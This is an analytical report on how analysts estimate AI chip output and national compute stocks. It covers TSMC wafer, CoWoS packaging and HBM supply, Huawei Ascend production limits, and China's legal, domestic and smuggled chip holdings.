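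Packaging yield adds comparatively little error. Epoch AI uses a yield of 95 to 99 per cent for CoWoS-S, the version for H100s and most custom chips. CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, had lower yields at first, but a design change fixed most of the problem by late 2024. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that the yield was above 98 per cent by May 2026.

Memory per chip is the easiest input to establish because vendors advertise it. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. But memory makers report their sales in dollars, so the analyst also needs a price per gigabyte, which varies by memory generation. At an assumed $15 per gigabyte and a 97 per cent packaging yield, $1 billion of memory is enough for about 810,000 H100s or 225,000 B300s.

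### Estimating wafer supply

TSMC names its process generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Blackwell belongs to the 5 nm family, while Rubin and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm. To estimate how many wafers TSMC sold, Epoch AI divides its revenue from each generation by an estimated wafer price of $17,000 to $22,000 for 3 nm and $16,000 to $19,000 for 5 nm. It then divides the result by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90 per cent, to include other manufacturers.

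Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer shipments were higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by between 4 and 13 per cent. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low for some quarters, since the real average changes with the mix of customers and process variants.

The 2026 results make that explanation more likely. The illustrative calculation below keeps the price at $20,000 and assumes that wafers bring in 85 per cent of TSMC's revenue, the ratio that Epoch's figures imply for late 2025. The 2026 revenue shares come from TSMC (2026) for the first quarter, TSMC (2026) for the second, and The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) for the third.

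| Quarter | TSMC revenue | 3 nm share of wafer revenue | 3 nm revenue | 3 nm wafers at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | 28% | $8.0bn | 400,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9bn | 25% | $7.6bn | 380,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 30% | $10.3bn | 515,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 33% | $13.1bn | 655,000 |

The last figure looks too high. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relays a report that TSMC would reach 180,000 3 nm wafers a month early in the fourth quarter, or 540,000 a quarter. For the quarter before, the revenue method gives 21 per cent more than that. Even at $22,000 a wafer, the top of Epoch's price range, it gives 595,000. The two figures would agree if the price were about $24,000.

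TSMC may have been producing more than its reported capacity, since Chiam and colleagues expected 3 nm lines to run at over 100 per cent of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. A higher price per wafer probably explains part of the gap too. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers across all processes in the third quarter, about 10 per cent more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). Its revenue in dollars grew by 16 per cent, so revenue per wafer rose by 5 or 6 per cent, partly because customers moved to newer processes. An analyst who uses the 2025 price is likely to overcount 3 nm wafers.

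TSMC gives some information on AI wafers directly, but only as growth rates. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC said demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026. An analyst can't turn that into a number of wafers without knowing how many TSMC made for accelerators in 2022.

### Estimating packaging supply

Epoch AI, drawing on industry reports, puts CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025, and it assumes that capacity grew linearly in between. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity rose from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month and averaged 53,750, or about 645,000 wafers for 2025. The low ends of both ranges give 600,000 and the high ends 690,000.

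Multiplying the year-end figure by 12 would give 840,000 wafers, 30 per cent too many. It is also a guess that capacity grew in a straight line over the year. If capacity had stayed at 37,500 until June and risen steadily after that, the year's total would have been about 548,000, below the low end of Epoch's range.

Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 have changed considerably. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and DIGITIMES projected 88,000. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited autumn estimates of over 106,000.

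The highest of these figures is 59 per cent above the lowest. The total for the year is less uncertain, because every estimate starts from roughly the same capacity in January. If capacity rises in a straight line from 70,000 wafers a month, the year's total is 0.95 million wafers for the lowest estimate, 1.06 million for the autumn one and 1.26 million for the highest. The highest total is then 33 per cent above the lowest.

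### Estimating memory supply

Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share, taken from the research firm Counterpoint. Micron, for example, reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue in its fiscal quarter to August 2025. If its share was 20 per cent, the whole market was worth about $10 billion that quarter.

When a total is estimated by dividing one supplier's output by its market share, a large supplier is a better starting point. If Micron's share were assumed to be 20 per cent but was really 21, the estimate would be 5 per cent too high. The same one-point error for a company with 60 per cent of the market would change the total by less than 2 per cent.

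Epoch then checks its quarterly figures against annual estimates. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion. Epoch is more confident in the annual totals than in any single quarter, partly because analysts disagree about market shares.

In their analysis of the memory shortage, Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 per cent cut in consumer device shipments would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand in 2026. This implies a rough total for HBM demand of 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes, which is enough for nearly 15 million B300s. At 16 B300s per wafer, the CoWoS estimates for 2026 give between 15 million and 20 million. These totals are illustrative and assume that every component goes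 into a B300. The real number depends on the mix of chips, since many accelerators are smaller and carry less memory.

### Capacity and output

A capacity figure describes how much a factory could process, which may differ from how much it processed. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the next. TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of 2025. Other customers used some of the remaining capacity, and some probably stood idle. An analyst who assumed that all CoWoS capacity in that period went to these four designers would have overcounted their chips by 16 to 20 per cent.

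Spare capacity in one packaging line doesn't necessarily relieve a shortage in another. In mid-2025, unsold stock was reportedly building up in CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L remained short. Newer chips may also pass through the factory more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

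News reports often confuse capacity with output. The headline of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, refers to output, but the article attributes the monthly figure to market chatter about a capacity expansion. In July 2026 the equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide who would get its orders. Delivery took at least seven to nine months, so machines ordered that month would have arrived between February and April 2027 at the earliest.

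The difference is largest for the outside companies that do similar packaging, such as ASE and Amkor. TrendForce's June article puts their new capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or at least 600,000 a year if fully used. DIGITIMES expects demand at these two companies to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026, which implies about 85,000 for 2026. Used as estimates of 2026 output, the two figures differ by a factor of seven. They could both be right, because TrendForce's figure is for capacity late in a ramp-up and DIGITIMES's is for demand over a whole year.

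These companies matter particularly for estimates of China's stock. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s meant for China when it learned it would get export licences. A count of TSMC's packaging alone would miss those chips.

### The resolving power of each component

The usefulness of a component count depends heavily on how much of the component goes into AI chips. To find the amount used for AI, the analyst subtracts all other uses from total supply. Suppose AI chips take a share $s$ of the supply, and the estimate of total supply has a relative error $e$. If the other uses are known exactly, the whole error falls on the AI part:

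$$\text{relative error in the AI part} = \frac{e}{s}$$

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used about 10 per cent of advanced logic wafers, 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity and 90 per cent of HBM by value. The table applies a 5 per cent error to each supply, and the last column converts that error into H100s. The conversion assumes 63 dies per wafer, a 70 per cent die yield, 29 packages per packaging wafer, memory at $15 per gigabyte and a 97 per cent packaging yield.

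| Component | Supply in 2025 | Share used by the four designers | Error in their chip output | H100s that 5% of supply could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3.8 million | 10% | 50% | 8.2 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 87% | 6% | 0.9 million |
| HBM | $35bn | 90% | 6% | 1.4 million |

A 5 per cent error in total wafers equals half of the four designers' output, while the same error in packaging or memory equals about 6 per cent of their output.

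An error of about 5 per cent is realistic. If both ranges are treated as 90 per cent intervals, Epoch's price range for 5 nm wafers corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.2 per cent, and the range of 600,000 to 690,000 CoWoS wafers corresponds to 4.2 per cent.

The analyst also has to estimate the other uses, and if that estimate is wrong by a fraction $f$, it adds an error of $f(1-s)/s$ to the AI estimate. A 10 per cent error in the wafers used for phones, laptops and other products would shift the AI estimate by 90 per cent, while the same error in the other uses of CoWoS would shift it by 1.5 per cent. According to Epoch AI, Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four designers' accelerators, so an outsider would need to know Apple's orders very precisely to get a useful estimate of AI chips from the wafer count.

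The exact shares are disputable, partly because Epoch AI derives them from its own sales estimates. Epoch also published a version with different assumptions about timing and inventory, which put the logic share at about 12 per cent and the packaging and memory shares above 90. Much larger corrections would still leave the components in the same order. With a logic share of 12 per cent, a 5 per cent error in the wafer count still equals 42 per cent of AI chip output.

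A finished chip needs a logic die, packaging and memory. Spare wafers could supply the logic dies for millions of uncounted H100s, but nobody could finish them without packaging and memory, which are much scarcer. An analyst can therefore use the packaging and memory counts to set an upper limit on how many chips might be missing from the wafer count.

Logic wafer counts are becoming more informative as accelerators move to 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues expect AI products to take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. A 5 per cent error in the 3 nm wafer count would equal about 8 per cent of the AI portion in 2026 and 6 per cent in 2027. The AI portion includes server processors and networking chips, so the analyst would still have to separate out the accelerators. The improvement also doesn't apply to Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell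 Rubin in 2026.

TSMC's packaging figures are starting to cover less of the market. AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, both server processors, now compete with accelerators for advanced packaging, and Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027. DIGITIMES forecasts that companies other than TSMC will package about 3.7 million of the 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, so a count based only on TSMC's CoWoS wafers would miss about one in seven.

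## Estimating Huawei's output without public accounts

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading domestic AI chips, but publishes neither revenue nor unit counts for them. It has a reason to keep the count secret, because an accurate figure could show American officials where their export controls are failing. Analysts therefore estimate output mainly from the parts Huawei could obtain.

The main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The older 910B has one die and four stacks. The dies come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and from a stock that TSMC made before it stopped supplying Huawei's intermediaries. The memory comes from a foreign stockpile, from smuggling, and in small amounts from Chinese makers such as CXMT.

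### The smallest limit

A spare die can't replace a missing memory stack, so the scarcest part sets the output:

$$N = y_p \times \min\left(\frac{D}{k},\ \frac{H}{m},\ C\right)$$

where

- $N$ is the number of finished chips;
- $D$ is the number of working dies available, including those in storage, and $k$ the number in each chip;
- $H$ is the number of memory stacks available, also including storage, and $m$ the number in each chip;
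- $C$ is the number of packages that the packaging lines can start;
- $y_p$ is the packaging yield.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis analysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC and that China bought 13 million foreign memory stacks. If all of these went into 910Cs, the dies would be enough for 1.45 million chips and the memory for about 1.6 million, before losses. Dies would therefore limit output if there were no other supply. Once SMIC had added 350,000 dies, memory would become the limit.

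Their forecast for 2026 shows that an error in estimating the more plentiful component matters little. They expected enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs, but enough memory from CXMT for only 250,000 to 300,000. The table uses 5 million and 250,000 to illustrate the rule, and leaves out stockpiles, smuggling and packaging losses.

| Supply | Dies are enough for | Memory is enough for | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
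| As forecast | 5.0m chips | 0.25m chips | 0.25m |
| Half as many dies | 2.5m | 0.25m | 0.25m |
| Twice as much memory | 5.0m | 0.5m | 0.5m |
| 25 times as much memory | 5.0m | 6.25m | 5.0m |

Averaging the two limits in the first row would give 2.6 million chips, about ten times too many.

When two limits are close together, errors in both matter and lower the expected output. Suppose the die limit and the memory limit are each estimated at 1 million chips, with independent, normal errors of 200,000 (one standard deviation). Expected output is then about 890,000, because whichever limit turns out lower determines output.

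### How many dies

Each 910C die measures about 665 mm², so a wafer holds about 80 of them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yield was below 50 per cent. At an assumed yield of 40 per cent, a wafer gives about 32 working dies.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei would ship 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs in 2025, which together contain 1.46 million dies. If SMIC had made all of them, it would have needed about 46,000 wafers over the year, or 3,800 a month, before packaging losses. That is 8 per cent of the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues give as SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

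Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Ascend dies would have taken 19 per cent of that starting capacity. Huawei may not get all the wafers it wants, since phone chips and its rival Cambricon's AI chips need the same production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But a twofold disagreement about capacity doesn't change the estimate of Ascend output as long as memory is scarcer than wafers.

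Estimates of Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies range from over 2 million, in Blablová and Rahman's article, to 2.9 million, from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through the Chinese firm Sophgo. TSMC maintains that it complied with all regulations. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. The higher estimate would therefore require a yield of about 72 per cent, which is plausible for TSMC.

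Huawei's stock of TSMC dies makes it hard to tell how much SMIC has contributed. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the Ascends of 2024 and 2025 contain about 2.0 million dies. Even if one package in five failed, Huawei would have needed only 2.5 million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied. It could therefore have built all of those chips without SMIC. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, suspects that something close to this happened, partly because Huawei planned new chips for 2026 with a lower rated speed than the 910C.

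The new chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to improve yield. If defects occur at random, a process that yields 40 per cent on the old die would yield about 58 per cent on the new one, and each wafer would produce about 82 working dies instead of 32. At an 80 per cent packaging yield, making a million 950s a year would then take about 2,500 wafers a month, still a small part of SMIC's capacity on either estimate.

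### How much memory

The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in that month. They estimate a total of 13 million stacks when other suppliers and routes are included.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this was left for 2026 by subtracting what Huawei had already used. It assumes 16 gigabytes per stack, an 80 per cent share for Huawei and an 80 per cent packaging yield.

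| Step | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks | 208 |
| Huawei's 80% share | 166 |
| Memory inside 300,000 910Bs | 19 |
| Memory inside 610,000 910Cs | 78 |
| Memory used, including failed packages | 122 |
| **Left at the start of 2026** | **45** |

The remainder is enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. Like the AI share of logic wafers, it is much less certain than the total it comes from. It would have been enough for 410,000 chips if Huawei had received 90 per cent of the stacks, but only 150,000 if Huawei had received 70 per cent.

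Smuggled memory adds to the stockpile. Epoch AI treats unusual rises in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as payments for smuggled HBM, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, since revenue can rise for other reasons.

There is less evidence about packaging capacity. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are expanding, but give no total for Ascend packages. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the limit through 2028 and notes that its figures would be upper bounds if dies or packaging ran short first.

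### The conflicting figures for 2025

Published estimates of Ascend output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI and McGuire collect most of them.

| Origin of the estimate | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | – | – | 300,000–400,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – |
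| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate is about 800,000, but Epoch gives most weight to SemiAnalysis's figure because SemiAnalysis provides more detail. Epoch's estimate therefore adds little independent evidence.

Confusing dies with chips would not explain the whole gap, because it could turn 800,000 into 400,000 but not into 200,000. SemiAnalysis also lists its units by model, so it is unlikely to have made this mistake.

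Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, but this doesn't fit the memory evidence well. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that CXMT's HBM was at an early stage of verification in January 2026. Almost no Ascend chips made in 2025 could therefore have contained Chinese HBM, and a count of only fully Chinese chips would have been close to zero. A count of chips with SMIC dies and foreign memory could have reached 200,000.

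The dates of the estimates also matter. The Commerce Department gave its projection for 2025 in June of that year, while SemiAnalysis published its estimate in September. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That figure may actually be for 2026, because it is very close to SemiAnalysis's published forecast for that year, when it expected the foreign memory to have run out.

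Revenue gives a partly independent check. Wu, in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, reports from unnamed sources that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025. If it sold 200,000 chips, each would have brought in $37,500. But according to TrendForce, a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026, or about $12,900 at an assumed 7 yuan to the dollar. At that price, $7.5 billion equals the revenue from about 580,000 boards, or more if some were cheaper 910Bs.

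The same check applies to the two high estimates. SemiAnalysis's 653,000 910Cs would have earned $8.4 billion alone, more than the reported total, so Huawei would have had to give discounts or carry some chips over unsold. Bernstein's 350,000 would have earned $4.5 billion, leaving about $8,600 of the reported revenue for each 910B. Revenue therefore fits Bernstein's mix slightly better, but the revenue and price figures are too uncertain to rule out SemiAnalysis's.

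Deployment figures are less decisive. In September 2026, Huawei claimed that over 1,000 Ascend 910C "super-nodes", systems of many linked chips, were in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each had 384 chips, like Huawei's best-known system, together they would contain at least 384,000 910Cs. But Huawei did not disclose the number of chips per node, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, and some of the chips may date from 2024 or 2026.

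An output of 200,000 for all Ascends therefore looks too low unless it covers only part of production. The remaining gap between Bernstein and SemiAnalysis comes mostly from the chip mix, and it widens when output is converted to H100e. Epoch AI estimates 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. At the same chip ratings, Bernstein's mix comes to about 390,000 H100e, which is below that interval. So the interval covers errors around SemiAnalysis's account of production much better than it covers the chance that the account is wrong.

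### CXMT's memory in 2026

Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei's output of HBM-based chips will depend mainly on CXMT and smuggling. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. In SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates, which Epoch AI uses, CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026.

The number of stacks depends heavily on how an analyst reads that growth. The following calculation is illustrative and assumes that production grows in a straight line during 2026:

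- Multiplying 30,000 by 12 gives 360,000 wafers for the year.
- If 30,000 is only the rate reached in December, the total falls to 210,000.
- If a wafer also takes five months to become part of a finished chip, only wafers started by July count. With an assumed average of 2,500 a month in late 2025, the total is about 100,000.

In Epoch AI's model, the last two adjustments, both for timing, cut the 2026 output of Ascends with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, to about 240,000 chips with four stacks each. If the packaging yield is 80 per cent, this implies that CXMT contributes about 1.4 million usable stacks in time for 2026, after allowing for the share Epoch assigns to other customers and for a smaller producer, XMC. Without the timing adjustments, the same wafers would appear to give 5.6 million. Forecasts of 2 million and 7 million stacks could therefore differ mainly because of timing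 assumptions, even if both analysts agreed about CXMT's factories.

The number of chips that a given number of HBM stacks can supply also depends on the chip. The 910C takes eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, while the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM, can use four stacks of 24 gigabytes. Two million stacks of the right type would be enough for 250,000 910Cs or 500,000 950DTs, before losses.

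The latest reports support the low end of the estimates. TrendForce relays a report that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, and plans a large expansion in 2027. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, finds that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November 2026. Huawei says it uses HBM of its own design but has not disclosed who makes it. If Downing is right, even the estimate of 1.4 million stacks may be too high, or the memory in the new chips may come from somewhere else.

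### The newest estimates for 2026

SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. McGuire used 1 million as his middle case and 2 million as an aggressive one. Epoch AI's newer median is 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei itself expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. The last column below uses rated speeds of about 0.5 H100e for a 950 and 0.8 for a 910C.

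| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Half of the chips in this estimate use no HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses a type of memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. Huawei sells the chip for processing the user's input, a stage of running a model where slow memory matters less. An analyst who applied the HBM limit to every Ascend would miss 750,000 chips. Analysts have to apply the smallest-limit rule separately to each design, and a producer short of one part may change the design.

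The 750,000 figure is only a reported production target, and Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that full-scale shipments would come in the second half of the year. Expected revenue is another reason for caution. At start-of-year prices of about 60,000 yuan for the 950PR and 90,000 for the 910C, Epoch's numbers of those two chips would bring in about $12 billion. Huawei reportedly expected that much from all its AI chips in 2026, which leaves nothing for 320,000 950DTs. Huawei may charge large customers less, or it may sell most of the 950DTs in 2027, but total sales could also fall short of 1.5 million.

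### Dies and memory in storage

Dies and memory in storage are unfinished chips. They use no electricity and earn Huawei no chip revenue, and they don't count as domestic production in the mass balance until a factory packages them. Even an accurate count of finished accelerators would therefore miss them.

How quickly Huawei could turn dies and memory into finished chips depends on which is scarcer. If SMIC makes more dies than Huawei has memory for, Huawei can store the surplus until more HBM arrives. For example, a million smuggled 16-gigabyte stacks would cost about $240 million at $15 per gigabyte. Combined with 250,000 stored dies at an 80 per cent packaging yield, they would make 100,000 910Cs, or about 80,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues allege that, after the controls took effect, some HBM entered China mounted on non-functional chips, so import records might not list it as memory.

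Lower estimates of finished chips also imply larger stores of parts. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei had put 610,000 910Cs' worth of the memory stockpile into finished chips by the start of 2026, leaving enough for another 280,000. If Huawei had used only 200,000 910Cs' worth and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the remaining memory would have been enough for 690,000.

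## From world output to one country's stock

Analysts estimate a world total from revenue and component counts, then divide it among countries using sellers' accounts, buyers' spending, data-centre surveys, customs records and the amount of work each country's AI services do. These sources can place the same chip in different countries.

### Sellers and owners

Vendors report revenue by region, but the region is usually based on the customer's address, and the customer may send the chips elsewhere. Megaspeed, for example, is a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the other 50,000 among the chips that may have gone to China, though it accepts that none may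 have. A chip sold to Megaspeed could therefore be invoiced to Singapore and recorded as an import to Malaysia, but be located in China.

A chip's model is sometimes a better guide to its destination than the invoice. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so Epoch AI estimates China's legal purchases mainly from Nvidia's revenue on those models, although some of the chips went elsewhere. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to customers outside China in the quarter to July 2025. At Epoch's 2024 price of about $12,200 each, that is about 53,000 chips (8,000 H100e), less than 4 per cent of the number of H20s that China probably bought.

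Most other chips have no such link to a country, so Epoch AI estimates how many the largest buyers own. Nvidia said in several quarters of 2025 that large cloud providers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Analysts' estimates for 2024 had given Microsoft, Amazon and Google only 37 per cent combined, too little to fit Nvidia's statement unless Oracle's share was very large. Epoch therefore raised Amazon and Google to about 9 per cent each and kept Microsoft at 21. It also raised Meta from 11 to 13 per cent, because at 11 per cent Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres.

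According to Epoch AI, these five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, including Google's and Amazon's own chips. All five are American, but they also run data centres abroad, so their share does not measure how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

### Buildings and borders

Satellite images show where a data centre is, but not what is inside. In an August 2026 image of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI judged that one building was in operation because its structure was complete and its cooling-tower fans showed the coloured smears that moving parts leave in such images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) combines the images with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips to estimate 170 megawatts of computing equipment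 and 81,000 H100e.

Converting megawatts to chips depends on knowing the chip model. Epoch's estimate for Horinger is about 480 H100e per megawatt, because Epoch assumes that the site runs Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Its figure for OpenAI, 1.7 million H100e on 1.9 gigawatts, is about 890 per megawatt. An analyst who knew only Horinger's power and applied OpenAI's ratio would get about 150,000 H100e, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for the site.

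Researchers also have to find the data centres that hold the chips. In early 2025, Epoch AI's public list of GPU clusters covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's computing power. Coverage varied widely by chip and by company. Epoch estimates that the list included 20 to 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s but only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for China. It covered 43 per cent of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's.

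*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the list, puts 75 per cent of the listed performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. If the list covered both countries equally well, China's capacity would be a fifth of America's. If it covered 20 per cent of American capacity and 10 per cent of Chinese capacity, the ratio would be two-fifths. If those coverage rates were reversed, it would be a tenth. Such a list is therefore useful mainly as a lower limit and for checking particular sites.

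Customs records cover far more chips, but classify them poorly. Tom's Hardware notes that customs codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Records of chip imports also miss most of the trade. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3 per cent of world imports, though it used about a quarter of the world's chips. Much of the difference presumably arrived inside finished products, which customs offices file under other codes.

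Many servers also cross more than one border. S&P Global (2026) reports that servers led a 146 per cent rise in Mexico's imports from Taiwan in the year to June 2026. Mexico in turn supplied 34.5 per cent of American server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36 per cent, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. An analyst who added up Mexican and American imports would double-count any server that took this route. Subtracting Mexico's exports, as the mass balance requires, corrects the count, but the records are in dollars, and a server gains value when a Mexican factory adds parts to it.

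Mismatches between two countries' records, such as the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between China's and Malaysia's, are harder to interpret. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but so would a legitimate shipment through Hong Kong that Malaysia recorded as going to Hong Kong and China recorded as coming from Malaysia.

### China's stock by source

The table gives one estimate for each way China acquires chips, up to about the end of 2025. The figures for legal imports and domestic chips come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's 2026 count for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The figure for smuggled chips comes from Epoch.

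| Source | Central value (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 |
| **Sum of central values** | **about 2.0 million** | |

The limits do not add up the way the central values do, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low.

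Legal imports have the narrowest interval because the sellers are public companies. Nearly three-quarters of the total are H800s and H20s, which Nvidia made for China. The least certain part is the A100s that China bought before the US export controls of October 2022, since Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

This row hardly changed in early 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had American licences to sell H200s to China but had not shipped any by late May. American rules required the buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. If the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong entered the mainland, legal imports would more than double.

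Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of domestic chips. The other nine designers in ChinaTalk's count sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but most were slow, so they add only about 200,000 H100e. The central value is much closer to the top of the interval than the bottom, which seems right given the lower estimates of Ascend output from Bernstein and others. Some of the smaller designers' figures stop in mid-2025, so their contribution may be slightly underestimated.

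Epoch estimates that China owns just over 5 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e, or a little over 1 million. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and those designed by Chinese companies other than Huawei. Removing the same items from the table leaves about 1.16 million H100e, so most of the gap between the 1 million and 2 million estimates comes from which chips each one counts.

Applying the customs-based share of about 10 per cent to the same world total gives 2 million H100e. This supports the table to some extent, because Chinese import records may include smuggled servers declared on arrival. But the 10 per cent is rounded, and all these estimates rely on similar evidence about Huawei.

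### The smuggled chips

No vendor or customs office reports chips as smuggled, so Epoch estimated their number in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100e left legitimate supply chains. Epoch then adjusts this figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that don't pass through these sellers.

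| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

To combine the diversion and resale estimates, Epoch repeatedly drew one random value from each distribution and took a weighted average, with more weight on diversion because its evidence includes specific quantities. The average of two draws is extreme only when both are extreme or one is very extreme, so the combined interval is narrower than either original. Averaging also raises the median because both distributions have long upper tails, which is why the combined median is closer to the resale figure even though diversion had more weight.

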